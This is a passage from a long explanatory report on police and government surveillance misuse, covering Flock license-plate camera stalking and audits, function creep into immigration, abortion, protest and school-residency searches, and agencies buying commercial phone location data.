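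Other officers are often the first to notice misuse. In Orange City, Florida, officer Jarmarus Brown looked up his ex-girlfriend at least 69 times, her mother at least 24 times and her father at least 15 times, according to 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*. A colleague in a police cruiser saw the ex-girlfriend's car on Brown's screen and told him to stop because he could get in trouble. Brown said he knew that and would stop. Informal warnings like this one are not recorded in misuse statistics.

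Officials can also dismiss complaints about an officer. In Leechburg, Pennsylvania, Alexandria Griffith says she repeatedly told the police department and the district attorney's office that her husband, an officer, was stalking and threatening her, and that both dismissed it. He had sent her a screenshot of her license plate in the search results. Within days, according to a police report, he confronted her at her parents' home with a gun. He later pleaded guilty to stalking and official oppression and served about 11 months in jail.

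Griffith knew what her husband was doing, which is unusual. In Stow, Massachusetts, a woman who says she changed her identity to escape an abusive police officer learned from the website Have I Been Flocked that he had been searching for her. She might never have known if her town's logs had not reached the site.

Misuse of police databases was hard to detect even before Flock. Carol Gibbs, who administered a database for the Illinois State Police, told the Associated Press in 2016 that if an agency's officers made 10,000 queries in a month, her office could not tell which were improper unless someone complained. A Delaware official said no system could block an officer from looking up an ex-wife's new boyfriend, because the boyfriend might really have become a suspect. When a department does find misuse, it may punish it lightly. Over ten years, Denver punished 25 officers for misusing databases,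 and most received no more than a reprimand.

The way cases come to light changed during 2026. Internal safeguards had uncovered only a few of the stalking cases in a review the Institute for Justice first published in April. By mid-October, the institute's database held roughly 215 personal or unspecified cases. At least 16 of them mentioned an audit, and all but two of those dated from May 2026 or later. According to the entries, reporters uncovered ten cases, and the person searched or another member of the public uncovered seven. Most entries do not record how the case was discovered.

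Reporters have probably found more than those ten. A USA Today investigation led agencies to arrest, fire, suspend or investigate at least 27 employees, according to Money Talks News' *One of Nation’s Most Prolific Flockers Sent to Prison for Misuse* (2026). One of them was Zachary Klein, the Lufkin officer whom prosecutors had accused of more than 10,000 searches, a number that has since risen to 25,000. He pleaded guilty to 100 felony counts, and on September 30 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison. The district attorney said his misconduct had jeopardized an open manslaughter case.

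Repeated searches exposed several of these officers. In Eastpointe, Michigan, USA Today's reporters found one officer who had looked up the same plate 60 times in a day and another who had searched for a single plate more than 600 times in ten months. Anyone with the search log and a spreadsheet can check for such repetition, as long as the agency has not blanked out the plates. The newspaper found these searches before the department did, which suggests the department had not checked.

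### What the audits of summer 2026 found

In the summer of 2026, police agencies, many of them in Georgia, began to audit their own searches. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes the firings and arrests that followed these audits and public outcry at local government meetings. Besides the 14 people in Albany, Savannah and Bibb County, the DeKalb County police suspended eight officers and fired a sergeant. Three employees of the Coweta County sheriff resigned during an audit. Seven people at the Hall County sheriff's office resigned or were fired.

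These numbers would be far more useful with the number of users each agency had checked, but the Institute for Justice's entries never include that figure, and press accounts focus on the people who lost their jobs. The results can still be compared with the national rate. If only 0.15 percent of users misused Flock, Albany would need about 3,300 users to produce five offenders, far more than the police department in a city of about 70,000 people could have. At 1.5 percent, the rate that assumes one case in ten comes to light, Albany would need about 330 users, which is much closer to what a city of that size might have.

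That is good evidence that the known cases understate misuse in Albany. It is weaker evidence about the country, because an agency that audits its searches and finds nothing rarely makes the news, and some agencies started looking because they already had a suspect or a call from a reporter. Albany may be typical or one of the worst departments in Georgia.

The recent cases also appear to involve fewer searches than the earlier ones. Officers whose misuse came to light before 2026 had often searched hundreds or thousands of times. In Hall County, the sheriff's office fired one investigator over at least two improper searches and another over at least four, and a deputy resigned after running ten for a co-worker who had no access. One would expect this difference if the earlier cases came mostly from the small group of officers who searched so often that they were hard to miss.

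Some of this newly discovered misuse is minor. Fayetteville, Georgia, fired three officers for allegedly looking up themselves, friends or relatives. A deputy in Tift County was demoted for searching for himself. Moody, Alabama, fired an officer in a case where the police chief said there was "no victim". Defenders of the cameras could fairly object to counting such searches alongside Klein's, and fewer users must have stalked someone than have broken the rules. But an officer who looks up a friend's car may also be recording where that friend sleeps, and it is the officer who describes the person as a friend.

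Flock is requiring every police customer to use its audit tool by the end of 2026, so more officers will face this kind of check. If agencies publish how many users they reviewed, including agencies that found no misuse, the results could produce the first real national rate. Publishing only dismissals would add to the count of known cases without showing how many officers misuse the system.

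## How police tools spread beyond their stated purpose

An audit that catches an officer using police cameras to track a former partner will not flag an officer who uses them for a new purpose the agency has adopted. This expansion, known as function creep, can be lawful, and voters may want it. Whether it is abuse depends largely on what officials said when they adopted the tool, who approved the later use and whether a law prohibited it.

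### Plate readers and immigration enforcement

Flock Safety sold its cameras mainly to small towns, as a way to deal with carjackings and find missing people, according to 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*. Search logs from Danville, Illinois, showed that local and state police had run more than 4,000 searches on behalf of federal agents or with a possible immigration focus. Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide* places the searches between June 2024 and May 2025. Some searches under President Biden mentioned Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), but every search that gave "immigration" as its reason came after President Trump took office in January 2025. As federal policy changed, police ran these searches on cameras the towns already had, rather than on new ones bought to help with deportations.

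ICE has no contract with Flock, and Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) says the agency has no direct access to the company's cameras or data. But a local officer can run a search and pass the result to ICE. The agency has cooperation agreements with state and local police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026). A Florida trooper told the newspaper that ICE agents call him before an operation. If they can show him a warrant for arrest or deportation, he said, he checks where and when the person usually drives.

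The best count of these searches comes from the eight cameras of a school district in Alvin, Texas. The 74's *ICE Taps into School Security Cameras to Aid Trump's Immigration Crackdown* (2026) analyzed one month of the district's logs, from December 2025 to early January. More than 3,100 police agencies had searched the cameras over 733,000 times, and 30 of them gave immigration as the reason for 620 searches, or about one in 1,200 of the total. Searches for civil immigration cases, such as finding someone who is in the country unlawfully, were more than twice as common as searches for immigrants suspected or convicted of crimes.

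These officers' national lookups included the district's cameras automatically; the officers were not looking for people at schools. The same searches would appear in the logs of thousands of other agencies. The figure of 620 is also rough. One deputy in Grant County, Indiana, ran 238 of the searches in what his office called a confidential investigation. Police in Texas City said theirs were a clerical error, and a detective in Little Elm, Texas, had picked "immigration" while helping with a sex-crimes case and a terrorism case. The count would also miss any immigration search labeled "investigation."

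In August 2025, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis publicly enrolled nearly 800 fish and wildlife officers in 287(g), a federal program that gives local police some immigration powers. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reported that the logs of Ball State University in Indiana show 38 immigration searches by those officers the following January, each across more than 5,000 camera networks. Florida's voters can remove a governor who does this, but most of those cameras belong to towns whose residents can't vote in Florida. Jay Stanley of the ACLU doubts that many cities considered Florida's wildlife officers when they debated buying Flock cameras.

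People who support using the cameras for immigration enforcement have a good case. It is law enforcement, police have long helped federal agents find people, and installing a camera to catch car thieves gives other drivers on a public road no special claim to go undetected. Galveston County, Texas, says its deputies' searches led to several arrests. The new use is lawful in states that permit this cooperation, though councils that agreed only to a system for catching car thieves have reason to feel misled. The case is weaker where it relies on warrants, because deportation warrants are usually administrative, which means an immigration officer signed them and no judge reviewed the evidence.

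Washington State's Keep Washington Working Act bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, used logs and sharing settings to show that the U.S. Border Patrol had searched the data of at least 17 of the state's law enforcement agencies between May and August 2025. At least eight agencies had shared their data directly with the Border Patrol, while at least ten others had not explicitly authorized the searches.

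The police chiefs may not have known that federal agencies had access to their license plate data. Renton's deputy chief said his department never clicked a box to give federal agencies access, while Flock's spokeswoman said the company had never opted an agency into sharing it had not chosen (Kaste, 2025, *Some sanctuary states discover feds mining local license plate data*). NPR later added a clarification to Kaste's story because Flock had already admitted to San Diego officials that it had mistakenly opened their police data to other California departments. The most likely explanation for the access in Renton is Flock's national lookup, which one checkbox turns on, but the records don't show whether anyone checked it. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* reports that another department also did not realize it was sharing data with Customs and Border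 Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency. Flock then paused its federal pilot programs.

Police in Lynnwood, Washington, made promises about outside access before the city council approved the cameras. Two outside agencies then searched Lynnwood's data for immigration purposes, according to a local news report quoted by the campaign site DeFlock Lynnwood. The police said the breach surprised them and blamed poor communication from Flock, so the council would have received wrong information even if it had asked all the right questions.

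The University of Washington researchers found no documented immigration searches for three agencies, in Kittitas County, Mount Vernon and Olympia, and suggested that all three had limited sharing to police within the state. Their table supports this for only two. Kittitas County shared with agencies outside Washington, and its log covered a single month. Renton and Prosser listed no outside partners, but the Border Patrol searched their data. In-state sharing may well protect drivers, but a list of approved partners is poor evidence that a department has limited its sharing.

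Not every breach in Washington came from a confusing setting. In May 2025 someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and typed "ICE" as the reason. The researchers think this almost certainly broke state law. If so, it was abuse even if the officer thought he was doing a colleague a favor. New York has had similar cases. In August 2026 the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, documented that police in Nassau County and three cities or towns had run searches for ICE, just as a new state law required agencies to end their agreements with ICE.

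Police can also help ICE without running any searches. EFF describes an "Immigration Violator" hot list that ICE alone maintains and that a department can turn on in Flock's settings. The list covers people with administrative warrants as well as people deported for serious crimes. The local department gets the alerts and can decide whether to call ICE. On its public page, the police department in Sparks, Nevada, prohibits using its cameras for immigration enforcement, yet it had the list switched on. This may have been an oversight, since officers can subscribe to federal lists from a menu without thinking much about each one, but the department was still automatically doing what it had told residents it would not do.

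### A search for a woman after an abortion

On May 9, 2025, a sergeant in Johnson County, Texas, searched Flock's network for a woman's car and typed "had an abortion, search for female" as the reason. His first search covered a week of sightings on 17,684 cameras. His second covered a month on 83,345 cameras, some of them in Washington and Illinois, where the law protects abortion.

Sheriff Adam King said that the woman had given herself the abortion and that her family feared for her safety, according to 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman*. By his account, she was a missing person, and towns buy these cameras partly to find missing people. Flock repeated his account and accused its critics of spreading falsehoods.

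Records that EFF later obtained contradict much of it. Deputies had opened a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus" after the woman's partner reported her. The abortion had taken place about two weeks earlier, so there was no obvious medical emergency. According to the lead detective's affidavit, investigators collected the partner's photographs and the envelope the pills had come in, and asked the district attorney's office whether they could charge her. The office said Texas law did not allow it. The affidavit does not mention a worried family. When the woman came to the sheriff's office a week later, she wanted to report her partner for choking her and putting a gun to her head. Prosecutors have charged him in connection with the assault.

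The sergeant who ran the searches gave the safety explanation some support. He wrote that the partner's story made no sense and that he feared the man had hurt the woman and her children, according to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*. His fear was reasonable, given what the partner is now accused of. But he wrote this on June 5, nearly a month after the search and a week after it became national news, and he did not explain why he had entered an abortion as his reason. Flock responded to the later records by saying that officials stated the woman could not be charged, which they did after deputies had asked.

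The records therefore show that the sheriff's office investigated the abortion, but they don't settle why the sergeant searched. He may have been checking on the woman's welfare, gathering evidence about the abortion, or both. A welfare check would be within the cameras' purpose, and only the label would be wrong. But if he was gathering evidence about the abortion, he used other states' cameras for something those states try to prevent. Illinois, for example, requires outside police to promise in writing that they won't use its plate data to enforce abortion laws. EFF thinks the search may have broken the law there and in Washington.

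Someone who regards abortion as killing might welcome the search even on the second reading. Texas punishes people who provide abortions, so an officer could say he was looking for a witness against whoever had supplied the pills. Deputies discussed a possible civil lawsuit against the supplier. This argument justifies much police work inside Texas, but it is a much weaker reason to search cameras in Illinois, whose legislature had made the opposite choice about abortion. Nobody in Illinois or Washington had a chance to object, because the search took one officer a few seconds and the word "abortion" did not block it.

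### Protests, school places and loud music

Protest searches are rarer in the logs than immigration searches, and harder to judge. EFF examined more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies from December 2024 to October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, fewer than one in 10,000. The true number is probably higher, because about 20 percent of all the searches, roughly 2.4 million, were logged with vague reasons such as "investigation," though it's possible that none of those concerned protests.

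Some of the searches were meant to protect protesters. Police in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches after a tip that someone planned to cause harm at demonstrations, and a state officer in Arizona looked into a "rock threat" against a No Kings rally, one of the mass protests against the Trump administration. Few people would call this abuse. Other searches targeted a suspect who had also engaged in protected speech. The Border Patrol searched seven times for a driver who had made a rude gesture at its vehicles and had then allegedly pulled in front of one and slowed down until it had to brake hard. Federal prosecutors charged him. The gesture is protected speech, but the driving may have been a crime, so the searches were lawful if the driving prompted them.

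Many search entries list no crime. Tulsa police ran at least 38 searches that corresponded to protests, including one against deportation raids and one in support of the activist Mahmoud Khalil. Police in Tempe, Arizona, looked for any red vehicle within a certain period on the weekend of a No Kings rally. The California Highway Patrol ran dozens of searches in one day for a "DXE Operation." DxE is Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights group whose members sometimes break the law at factory farms.

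In most of these searches, an officer who typed "protest" may have been describing where a crime such as assault or vandalism happened, but the log doesn't contain enough information to confirm that. Some departments forbid using plate readers to monitor protected speech, but they can't enforce that rule if officers don't have to name a crime.

Police have also started using the cameras for very small matters. In May 2026 EFF reported that 26 agencies had run searches over noise complaints, from loud exhausts to house parties, and that agencies had also used searches to check job applicants. Police in Ridgeland, Mississippi, did both, although a former chief had told the press after the cameras went up that they helped with cases from "theft to crimes of violence." As with immigration, some of the search labels are misleading. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, said their "employment background"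 search was about a possible breach of a protective order that had come to light during a background check.

The school police in Buford, Georgia, ran the most searches of this kind, using more than 375 between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. These made up more than half of all their searches, and some covered over 5,800 networks across the country. The district, which is popular with parents outside it, says the practice protects places for families who live there. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, who ran 35 such searches, said they only investigated forms they already believed were false, and pointed out that lying on the form can be a felony.

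The defense is reasonable, since a false address can take a place from another child, but it doesn't justify searching on this scale. Finding out where a child sleeps doesn't require knowing whether her mother's car has been in Colorado. A search limited to a few local cameras, after someone has produced evidence of a false address, would answer the question with far less intrusion.

In early 2008, Poole Borough Council in southern England had its staff secretly watch Jenny Paton, her partner and their children for about three weeks to find out whether they lived in a school's catchment area, which they did. The council had authorized the surveillance itself under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA). The family complained to a tribunal and won.

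Parliament wrote RIPA to regulate covert surveillance by public bodies in general, including councils, which investigate matters such as benefit fraud and illegal dumping. British newspapers often described cases like this as councils misusing an anti-terrorism law, which was not quite accurate. The council could argue that it was using a power Parliament had given it, against a possible fraud. In August 2010 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance, rejected that argument. It ruled that the surveillance was not for a proper purpose under the act, was not proportionate, and breached the family's right to respect for private life.

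Paton's case was abuse in the legal sense, but councils' wider use of RIPA was mostly lawful. In its 2010 report *The Grim RIPA*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch counted 8,575 RIPA operations by 372 local authorities over about two years. Their targets ranged from serious fraud to dog fouling. Parliament responded with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which required councils to get a magistrate's approval first. New regulations also limited this kind of surveillance to offenses that carry at least six months in prison, with exceptions for selling alcohol or tobacco to minors. No similar requirement has ever applied to the Buford searches.

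### Powers justified by terrorism

Politicians and police have often cited terrorism to justify new surveillance powers, then used those powers for ordinary crime. The clearest American numbers concern delayed-notice warrants, or sneak-and-peek warrants, which let officers search a home in secret and tell the occupant later. Congress wrote them into federal statute in Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes how many requests judges receive, including requests to extend the delay.

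| Fiscal year | Requests | Drug cases | Terrorism cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,970 | 3,034 (76%) | 37 (0.9%) |
| 2011 | 6,775 | 5,093 (75%) | 31 (0.5%) |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 9,401 (84%) | 51 (0.5%) |

Critics treat these figures as proof that the government misled the public, but Section 213 covered evidence of any federal crime from the day it passed. The Justice Department also argued in a 2004 report that courts had allowed delayed-notice searches in drug cases for years before the law. When Senator Russ Feingold raised the issue in 2009, David Kris, a senior Justice Department official, replied that the power was meant for criminal cases, so its use in drug cases did not surprise him.

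This use was lawful and not abuse, because Congress had granted a broad power and a judge approved each search. But the justification had changed. Members of Congress voted on an emergency bill against terrorism, and exempted this section from the expiry date they put on many of the others. They would presumably have debated a drug bill for longer than six weeks. The episode is a reason to read what a bill permits rather than rely on what its sponsors say it is for. The public knows the numbers only because Congress added a reporting duty in 2006.

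Cell-site simulators are a worse case because police hid them from judges. A simulator, often called a Stingray after one model, imitates a cell tower so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identity and location. To find a suspect's phone, it has to collect data from the phones of everyone nearby. The Michigan State Police bought one in 2006, citing the war on terrorism. According to records the ACLU obtained, the force used its equipment in 128 cases in 2014, none of which concerned terrorism. In Baltimore, a detective testified in 2015 that the police had used simulators about 4,300 times since 2007.

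The FBI required local departments to sign non-disclosure agreements before they could have cell-site simulators. Baltimore's agreement obliged prosecutors to drop a case at the FBI's request rather than reveal how the device worked. Officers elsewhere often left the device out of their paperwork or did not go to a judge at all. The sheriff's office in Erie County, New York, used its simulator 47 times between 2010 and 2014 and got a court order for one of those uses, according to records released to the New York Civil Liberties Union.

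Baltimore police used a cell-site simulator to find Kerron Andrews, who was wanted for attempted murder, inside a house. They had obtained only an order to collect phone records and had not told the judge that they would use a simulator. In *State v. Andrews* (2016), a Maryland appeals court ruled that the police had needed a warrant, upheld a decision to exclude the evidence, and criticized the non-disclosure agreement for keeping courts from doing their job.

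Extending the devices' use from terrorism to attempted murder was lawful, and most people would welcome it. Concealing that use was abuse, and it may have harmed police work more than openness would have, since a judge would almost certainly have approved a search for Andrews. Supporters of the secrecy said that criminals would otherwise learn to avoid the devices. That was a reason to keep technical details from the public, but not to hide a search from the judge who had to authorize it.

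### Singapore's contact-tracing data

In March 2020, Singapore launched TraceTogether, a phone app that recorded which other users had been nearby. The government promised to use the data only to trace Covid-19 contacts. By the end of the year, more than 70 percent of residents had joined, partly because they expected to need the app or a matching token to enter shops and workplaces.

On January 4, 2021, Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament that police could obtain the app's data for criminal investigations. The Criminal Procedure Code already let them demand almost any data, and the promise had not changed that. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the app, said the next day that he had not thought of the code when he gave his earlier assurance, and that police had used the power once, in a murder case.

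The police's use of these records was a serious breach of trust, even though no law prohibited it and many people would want detectives to use whatever they could to solve a murder. People had handed over a record of whom they met because they were promised it would be used only in certain ways, and refusing was becoming impractical. If the police had asked beforehand, the government could have proposed an exception for murder to the public and seen whether people still joined.

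Within a month Parliament passed a law that let police access the data only to investigate seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. An official who misused the data could face a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. The law restricted police more than the code had but less than the promise, so they kept the new use in a narrower form. Singapore's case differs from the American ones mainly in how fast officials admitted the change. In Renton, for example, police learned of the change there from a university.

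### A camera network that kept to its purpose

These cases all came to light because something went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often tools stay within their limits. Some do, and the most useful comparison is another network of roadside cameras, the one Germany uses to collect motorway tolls from trucks. It began charging in 2005, with cameras on gantries that read plates to check for payment. Such data would obviously be useful to detectives.

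German law bars police from using road toll data in investigations. In 2003, while the toll system was still being tested, a local court in Gummersbach allowed investigators to have its data. Parliament then amended the toll law to forbid anyone to pass on, use or seize the data under any other law. Police therefore cannot get it through a general power to demand evidence, which is how Singapore's police obtained contact-tracing data.

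The limit on searching toll records held even during a serious shooting investigation. Between 2008 and 2013, a truck driver fired more than 700 shots at other vehicles on German motorways, one of which badly wounded a woman in the neck. Investigators could not search the toll records for trucks that had passed each scene, so the federal police set up their own plate readers along several stretches of motorway. They compared the trucks they recorded with the places and times of new shootings, and arrested the man in June 2013. A court later sentenced him to ten and a half years in prison.

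Police leaders argued afterward that they should have access to toll data in cases like this, and their argument is strong. The shootings went on for years, and police might have ended them sooner with the records. A legislature could reasonably add an exception for attempted murder that requires a judge to approve each search. The German case shows that a purpose limit can hold even when the police have an excellent reason to break it, though such a limit will sometimes block a search that most people would want.

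A smaller American example comes from Virginia, where the law lists the purposes for which agencies may use plate readers. In August 2026, officials in Henrico County cut off their fire marshals' access to Flock after a review found that the law did not allow it, according to the Institute for Justice. The fire marshals' uses were probably sensible, but the reviewers could check the searches against the law's list. There was no such list for the school police in Buford or the officers pursuing loud music in Ridgeland.

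## How agencies buy data they would need a warrant to demand

American agencies buy personal data that private companies have collected, and no federal statute requires them to get a warrant first. The Constitution would generally require one if they demanded much of the same data from a phone company. Data purchases are therefore the clearest test of what agencies do when the law leaves a gap.

### From a phone app to a federal agency

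Location records often come from ordinary apps, such as weather apps or games. The developer may have included a software development kit, which is ready-made code from another company that can read the phone's location and send it to that company. Apps can also share location through advertising. When an app has space for an ad, it can send a description of the phone, often with its location, to an advertising exchange, which passes it to many advertisers so that they can bid. All of them receive the data, even though only one wins the auction. ODNI (2022), a report that outside advisers wrote for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists both routes among the sources of the personal data now on sale.

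Data brokers are companies that gather and sell personal data, including records they combine from many apps. An agency can buy a copy of the records or pay for access to the broker's search tool.

Each record has an advertising ID, a code unique to one phone, instead of a name. It also includes the time and the device's type, operating system and GPS coordinates, according to *DHS Disregards Internal Policies and Avoids Fourth Amendment Protections* (Villegas Bravo, 2024), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC. Suppose a broker sells these invented records for one phone.

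| Time | Position |
|---|---|
| Monday, 2:10 a.m. | A house on Elm Street |
| Monday, 9:05 a.m. | A high school |
| Monday, 5:30 p.m. | A cancer clinic |
| Tuesday, 2:15 a.m. | The same house on Elm Street |

The phone's owner probably lives in the house where the phone spends its nights. Property records, which brokers also sell, list the house's owners, and the school's website shows which of them teaches there. The buyer can now attach a name to every record with the phone's code, including the visit to the clinic.

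In 2019, The New York Times obtained more than 50 billion location records from the phones of over 12 million Americans. Its reporters needed only minutes and some public information to start identifying the phones' owners. They followed President Trump's movements through the phone of one of his Secret Service agents. The owner of a phone with only a few scattered daytime records would be harder to identify, but agencies mostly want this data to follow phones over time.

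### Who has bought it

The Pentagon admits that it buys commercial data but has not disclosed how much, according to Just Security, so the public relies on reporters and members of Congress for the details. Motherboard found in 2020 that U.S. Special Operations Command had bought the locations of people who used a Muslim prayer app, downloaded over 98 million times worldwide, and other apps that millions of Americans had on their phones. The command works mainly abroad and has obvious reasons to want foreign data. Several branches of the military have also reportedly paid for a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing history.

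In an unusually specific account to Congress in January 2021, which ODNI reprints, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) said it was paying another agency to buy phone location data from around the world. When the data arrived, the DIA moved the U.S. locations into a separate database, which its staff could search only with approval from its lawyers, its compliance office and its senior leadership. It had given that permission five times in two and a half years.

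This is good evidence that an agency can restrain itself without a statute. The evidence would be stronger if the DIA had a strong reason to search the American data, but its job is foreign military intelligence. The agency also wrote the restriction itself and could drop it.

The FBI has been less specific. In 2023, then-director Christopher Wray told Congress that to his knowledge the bureau did not currently buy location data derived from internet advertising. On March 18, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden read that answer to Wray's successor, Kash Patel, and asked whether it was still true and whether Patel would commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel replied that the FBI "uses all tools," according to Gizmodo's *Kash Patel Admits the FBI Is Buying Private Data on Americans*. According to FedScoop (2026), he confirmed under oath that the bureau buys commercially available information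 and said the purchases are consistent with the Constitution and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act.

The Washington Times (2026) took this as confirmation that the FBI buys location data, and that reading is probably right, because Patel was answering a direct question about location data and declined to rule out buying it. However, his quoted answer does not mention location, and "commercially available information" could equally describe a subscription to a news archive.

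Wyden has also named the Internal Revenue Service and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) as buyers of phone locations, browsing data or both, according to Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*. The public knows most about CBP because an auditor examined how it and two other Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agencies used the data they had bought.

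### The audit at Homeland Security

The department's inspector general published that audit in September 2023. It covered CBP, ICE and the Secret Service. Under the E-Government Act of 2002, a federal agency must complete a privacy impact assessment before collecting identifiable information of this kind. The assessment explains what the agency will collect, why, who will receive it and how the agency will protect it. All three agencies used the location data without an approved assessment. Together they ran at least 71,000 queries in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, or about 100 a day.

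Villegas Bravo sets out the agencies' explanations. ICE considered the data "anonymized" and therefore not sensitive, so it sent its purchase request straight to the acquisition office without going through a privacy officer. But the inspector general found that both ICE and CBP had used the data to link devices to individuals. CBP and ICE also believed they could start using the data while an assessment was still being prepared. The Secret Service waited six months for approval, as it should have, and then decided its operational needs overrode the requirement.

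Judging by these explanations, officials found a legal requirement inconvenient, and nobody with the power to stop them was paying attention. There is no sign that anyone wanted to spy on a personal enemy. A privacy assessment would mainly have made the agencies think about the risks and tell the public, and they could still have bought the data.

Supervision was no better once the data was in use. Agents commonly shared accounts and passwords, and the agencies had no standard way of recording what they did with the data. The vendors kept audit logs of every query, but none of the supervisors the auditors interviewed mentioned reviewing them. Three years after the Secret Service began using the data, one of its officials did not know the logs existed.

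The audit also found that a CBP employee had used the location data to track coworkers. Someone reported this to CBP's internal-affairs office, and the agency "resolved" the matter "administratively," which could mean anything from a conversation to a suspension. Nobody asked the vendor for the logs, so CBP closed the case without the best evidence of how many people the employee had tracked or for how long. Nor did CBP begin supervising searches afterward.

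The very low rate of known misuse, one case in at least 71,000 queries, is no more reliable than the early counts of license plate reader misuse, because nobody was reviewing the searches and agents shared passwords. Uren (2026), in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash*, writes that the risk of the government abusing purchased data was previously theoretical, but it had already happened to coworkers at CBP.

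CBP collected phone locations from December 2018 to September 2023 and let its contracts expire that year. The law requires a privacy assessment before collection begins, but DHS (2024) published one about eleven months after it ended, to notify the public of what it called "short-term collection."

In FedScoop's *ICE pursuing privacy approvals related to controversial phone location data*, CBP said it had no need for the data once the contracts ran out. This weakens the claim that border agencies can't do without it, although CBP left open buying it again. ICE also told FedScoop that it had stopped, but 404 Media reported in September 2025 that ICE was buying a tool that tracks hundreds of millions of phones.

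The inspector general made eight recommendations. The one calling for a department-wide policy on this data was still open on September 9, 2026, almost three years later, according to *DHS telemetry audit and the policy recommendation that remains open* (2026). DHS has therefore not yet satisfied the inspector general on this point, though that doesn't prove it has no safeguards.

### Is a purchase a search?

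Agencies defend these purchases by distinguishing buying data from demanding it. In *Carpenter*, the 2018 ruling on cell-site records, police had forced a phone company to hand over data. A broker sells data willingly and charges the government the same sort of price as anyone else. The DIA told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence purposes.

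The DIA did not give its reasoning, but the 2022 report by ODNI's advisers suggested several theories that might support the DIA's position. The third-party doctrine might still apply to some purchased data, because people gave it to a company. Intelligence work might count as a "special need," for which courts excuse the government from the usual warrant rules. Or the seller might be able to consent on the user's behalf, as one housemate can let the police into a shared home when the other is not there to object.

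Critics reply that the Fourth Amendment protects the person whose movements the records reveal. The Court in *Carpenter* was concerned with the suspect's privacy, not with any burden on the phone company, and an agency learns just as much about someone from data it buys. The June 2026 ruling in *Chatrie* helps the critics against the first theory because the Court refused to treat turning on a phone's location feature as giving up privacy. The housemate comparison also looks weak, since housemates know they share a home and can be there to object, whereas most phone users have never heard of the broker selling their data.

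The harder problem for critics is that the data is on sale, so a court could decide that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in something any company may buy. The advisers offer a good answer, though it is an argument about policy, not law. When the rules for intelligence agencies took shape, Americans knew that the phone book and the newspaper were public, and they could usually stay out of both. Far fewer people understand what brokers sell today, and hardly anyone can keep their own data out of it.

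On balance, the critics have the stronger case when police buy an American's location history for a criminal investigation, but the answer is less clear for foreign intelligence. Even there, the government has not always acted as if it were sure of its position. The advisers note that ODNI committed in writing to collecting persistent location data under surveillance provisions that require probable cause, while the reach of *Carpenter* remained uncertain.

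Since June 2026, court cases about location data have mostly concerned government demands for it. Cushing reports in *3rd party doctrine* that a federal judge in Mississippi has upheld the rejection of four FBI applications for "tower dumps," which would have identified every phone that connected to certain cell towers. Neither this ruling nor *Chatrie* decides whether the same rules apply when an agency buys the data. That question may take a long time to reach a court, because people rarely find out that an agency has bought their data and so don't know to sue.

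The Supreme Court did restrict sellers in early June 2026, when it ruled 8–1 for the Federal Communications Commission, which had fined AT&T and Verizon over the sale of access to their customers' locations, according to Bode, Cushing and Masnick in *location data*. The ruling affects phone companies, but most of the data described here comes from apps.

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which Patel cited, has a similar limit. It generally bars communications companies from voluntarily giving their customers' records to the government, but it does not bar brokers outside that category from selling the data they have gathered. An agency can therefore comply with the act while buying much of the information the act was meant to keep from it.

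### How the rules came to favor buying in bulk

Intelligence agencies have their own rules on information about Americans, but according to the 2022 advisory report, those rules did little to limit purchases. The rules class anything the public can buy as publicly available, which puts a record of someone's movements in the same category as a newspaper article. Agencies are also supposed to prefer the least intrusive way of collecting information, and the rules treat public sources as the least intrusive. An officer interested in one person may therefore find it easier to buy data on millions of people than to seek an order aimed at that person. The advisers thought agencies were "essentially encouraged" to acquire commercial data over other sources.

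They also found that the intelligence community did not know what it was buying. An attempt in early 2021 to list its agencies' purchases had not produced complete or reliable results, so the advisers had to work from samples. Their report did not cover data that brokers sell only to governments. In *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, Baumohl (2023) concludes that the agencies didn't know how much data they were collecting, what types it included, or what they were doing with it. This is a fair reading, because the advisers' first recommendation was that the agencies find these things out.

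The advisers warned that officials could use purchased data to spy on romantic partners, as officials had done with other intelligence data, but they did not accuse any agency of abusing purchased data. They also observed that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, yet could now buy much of the data such devices would have recorded.

ODNI responded in May 2024 with a policy framework for all 18 intelligence agencies, and later replaced it with a revised version, the *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*. Space Force (2026) guidance shows that military intelligence units still work under the revised framework. Before acquiring "sensitive" data, the framework requires an agency to assess the privacy risks, consider whether filtering or masking would reduce them, and get approval from its head or a senior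 delegate. The agency must also report its purchases to ODNI every year, and ODNI must publish a report every two years.

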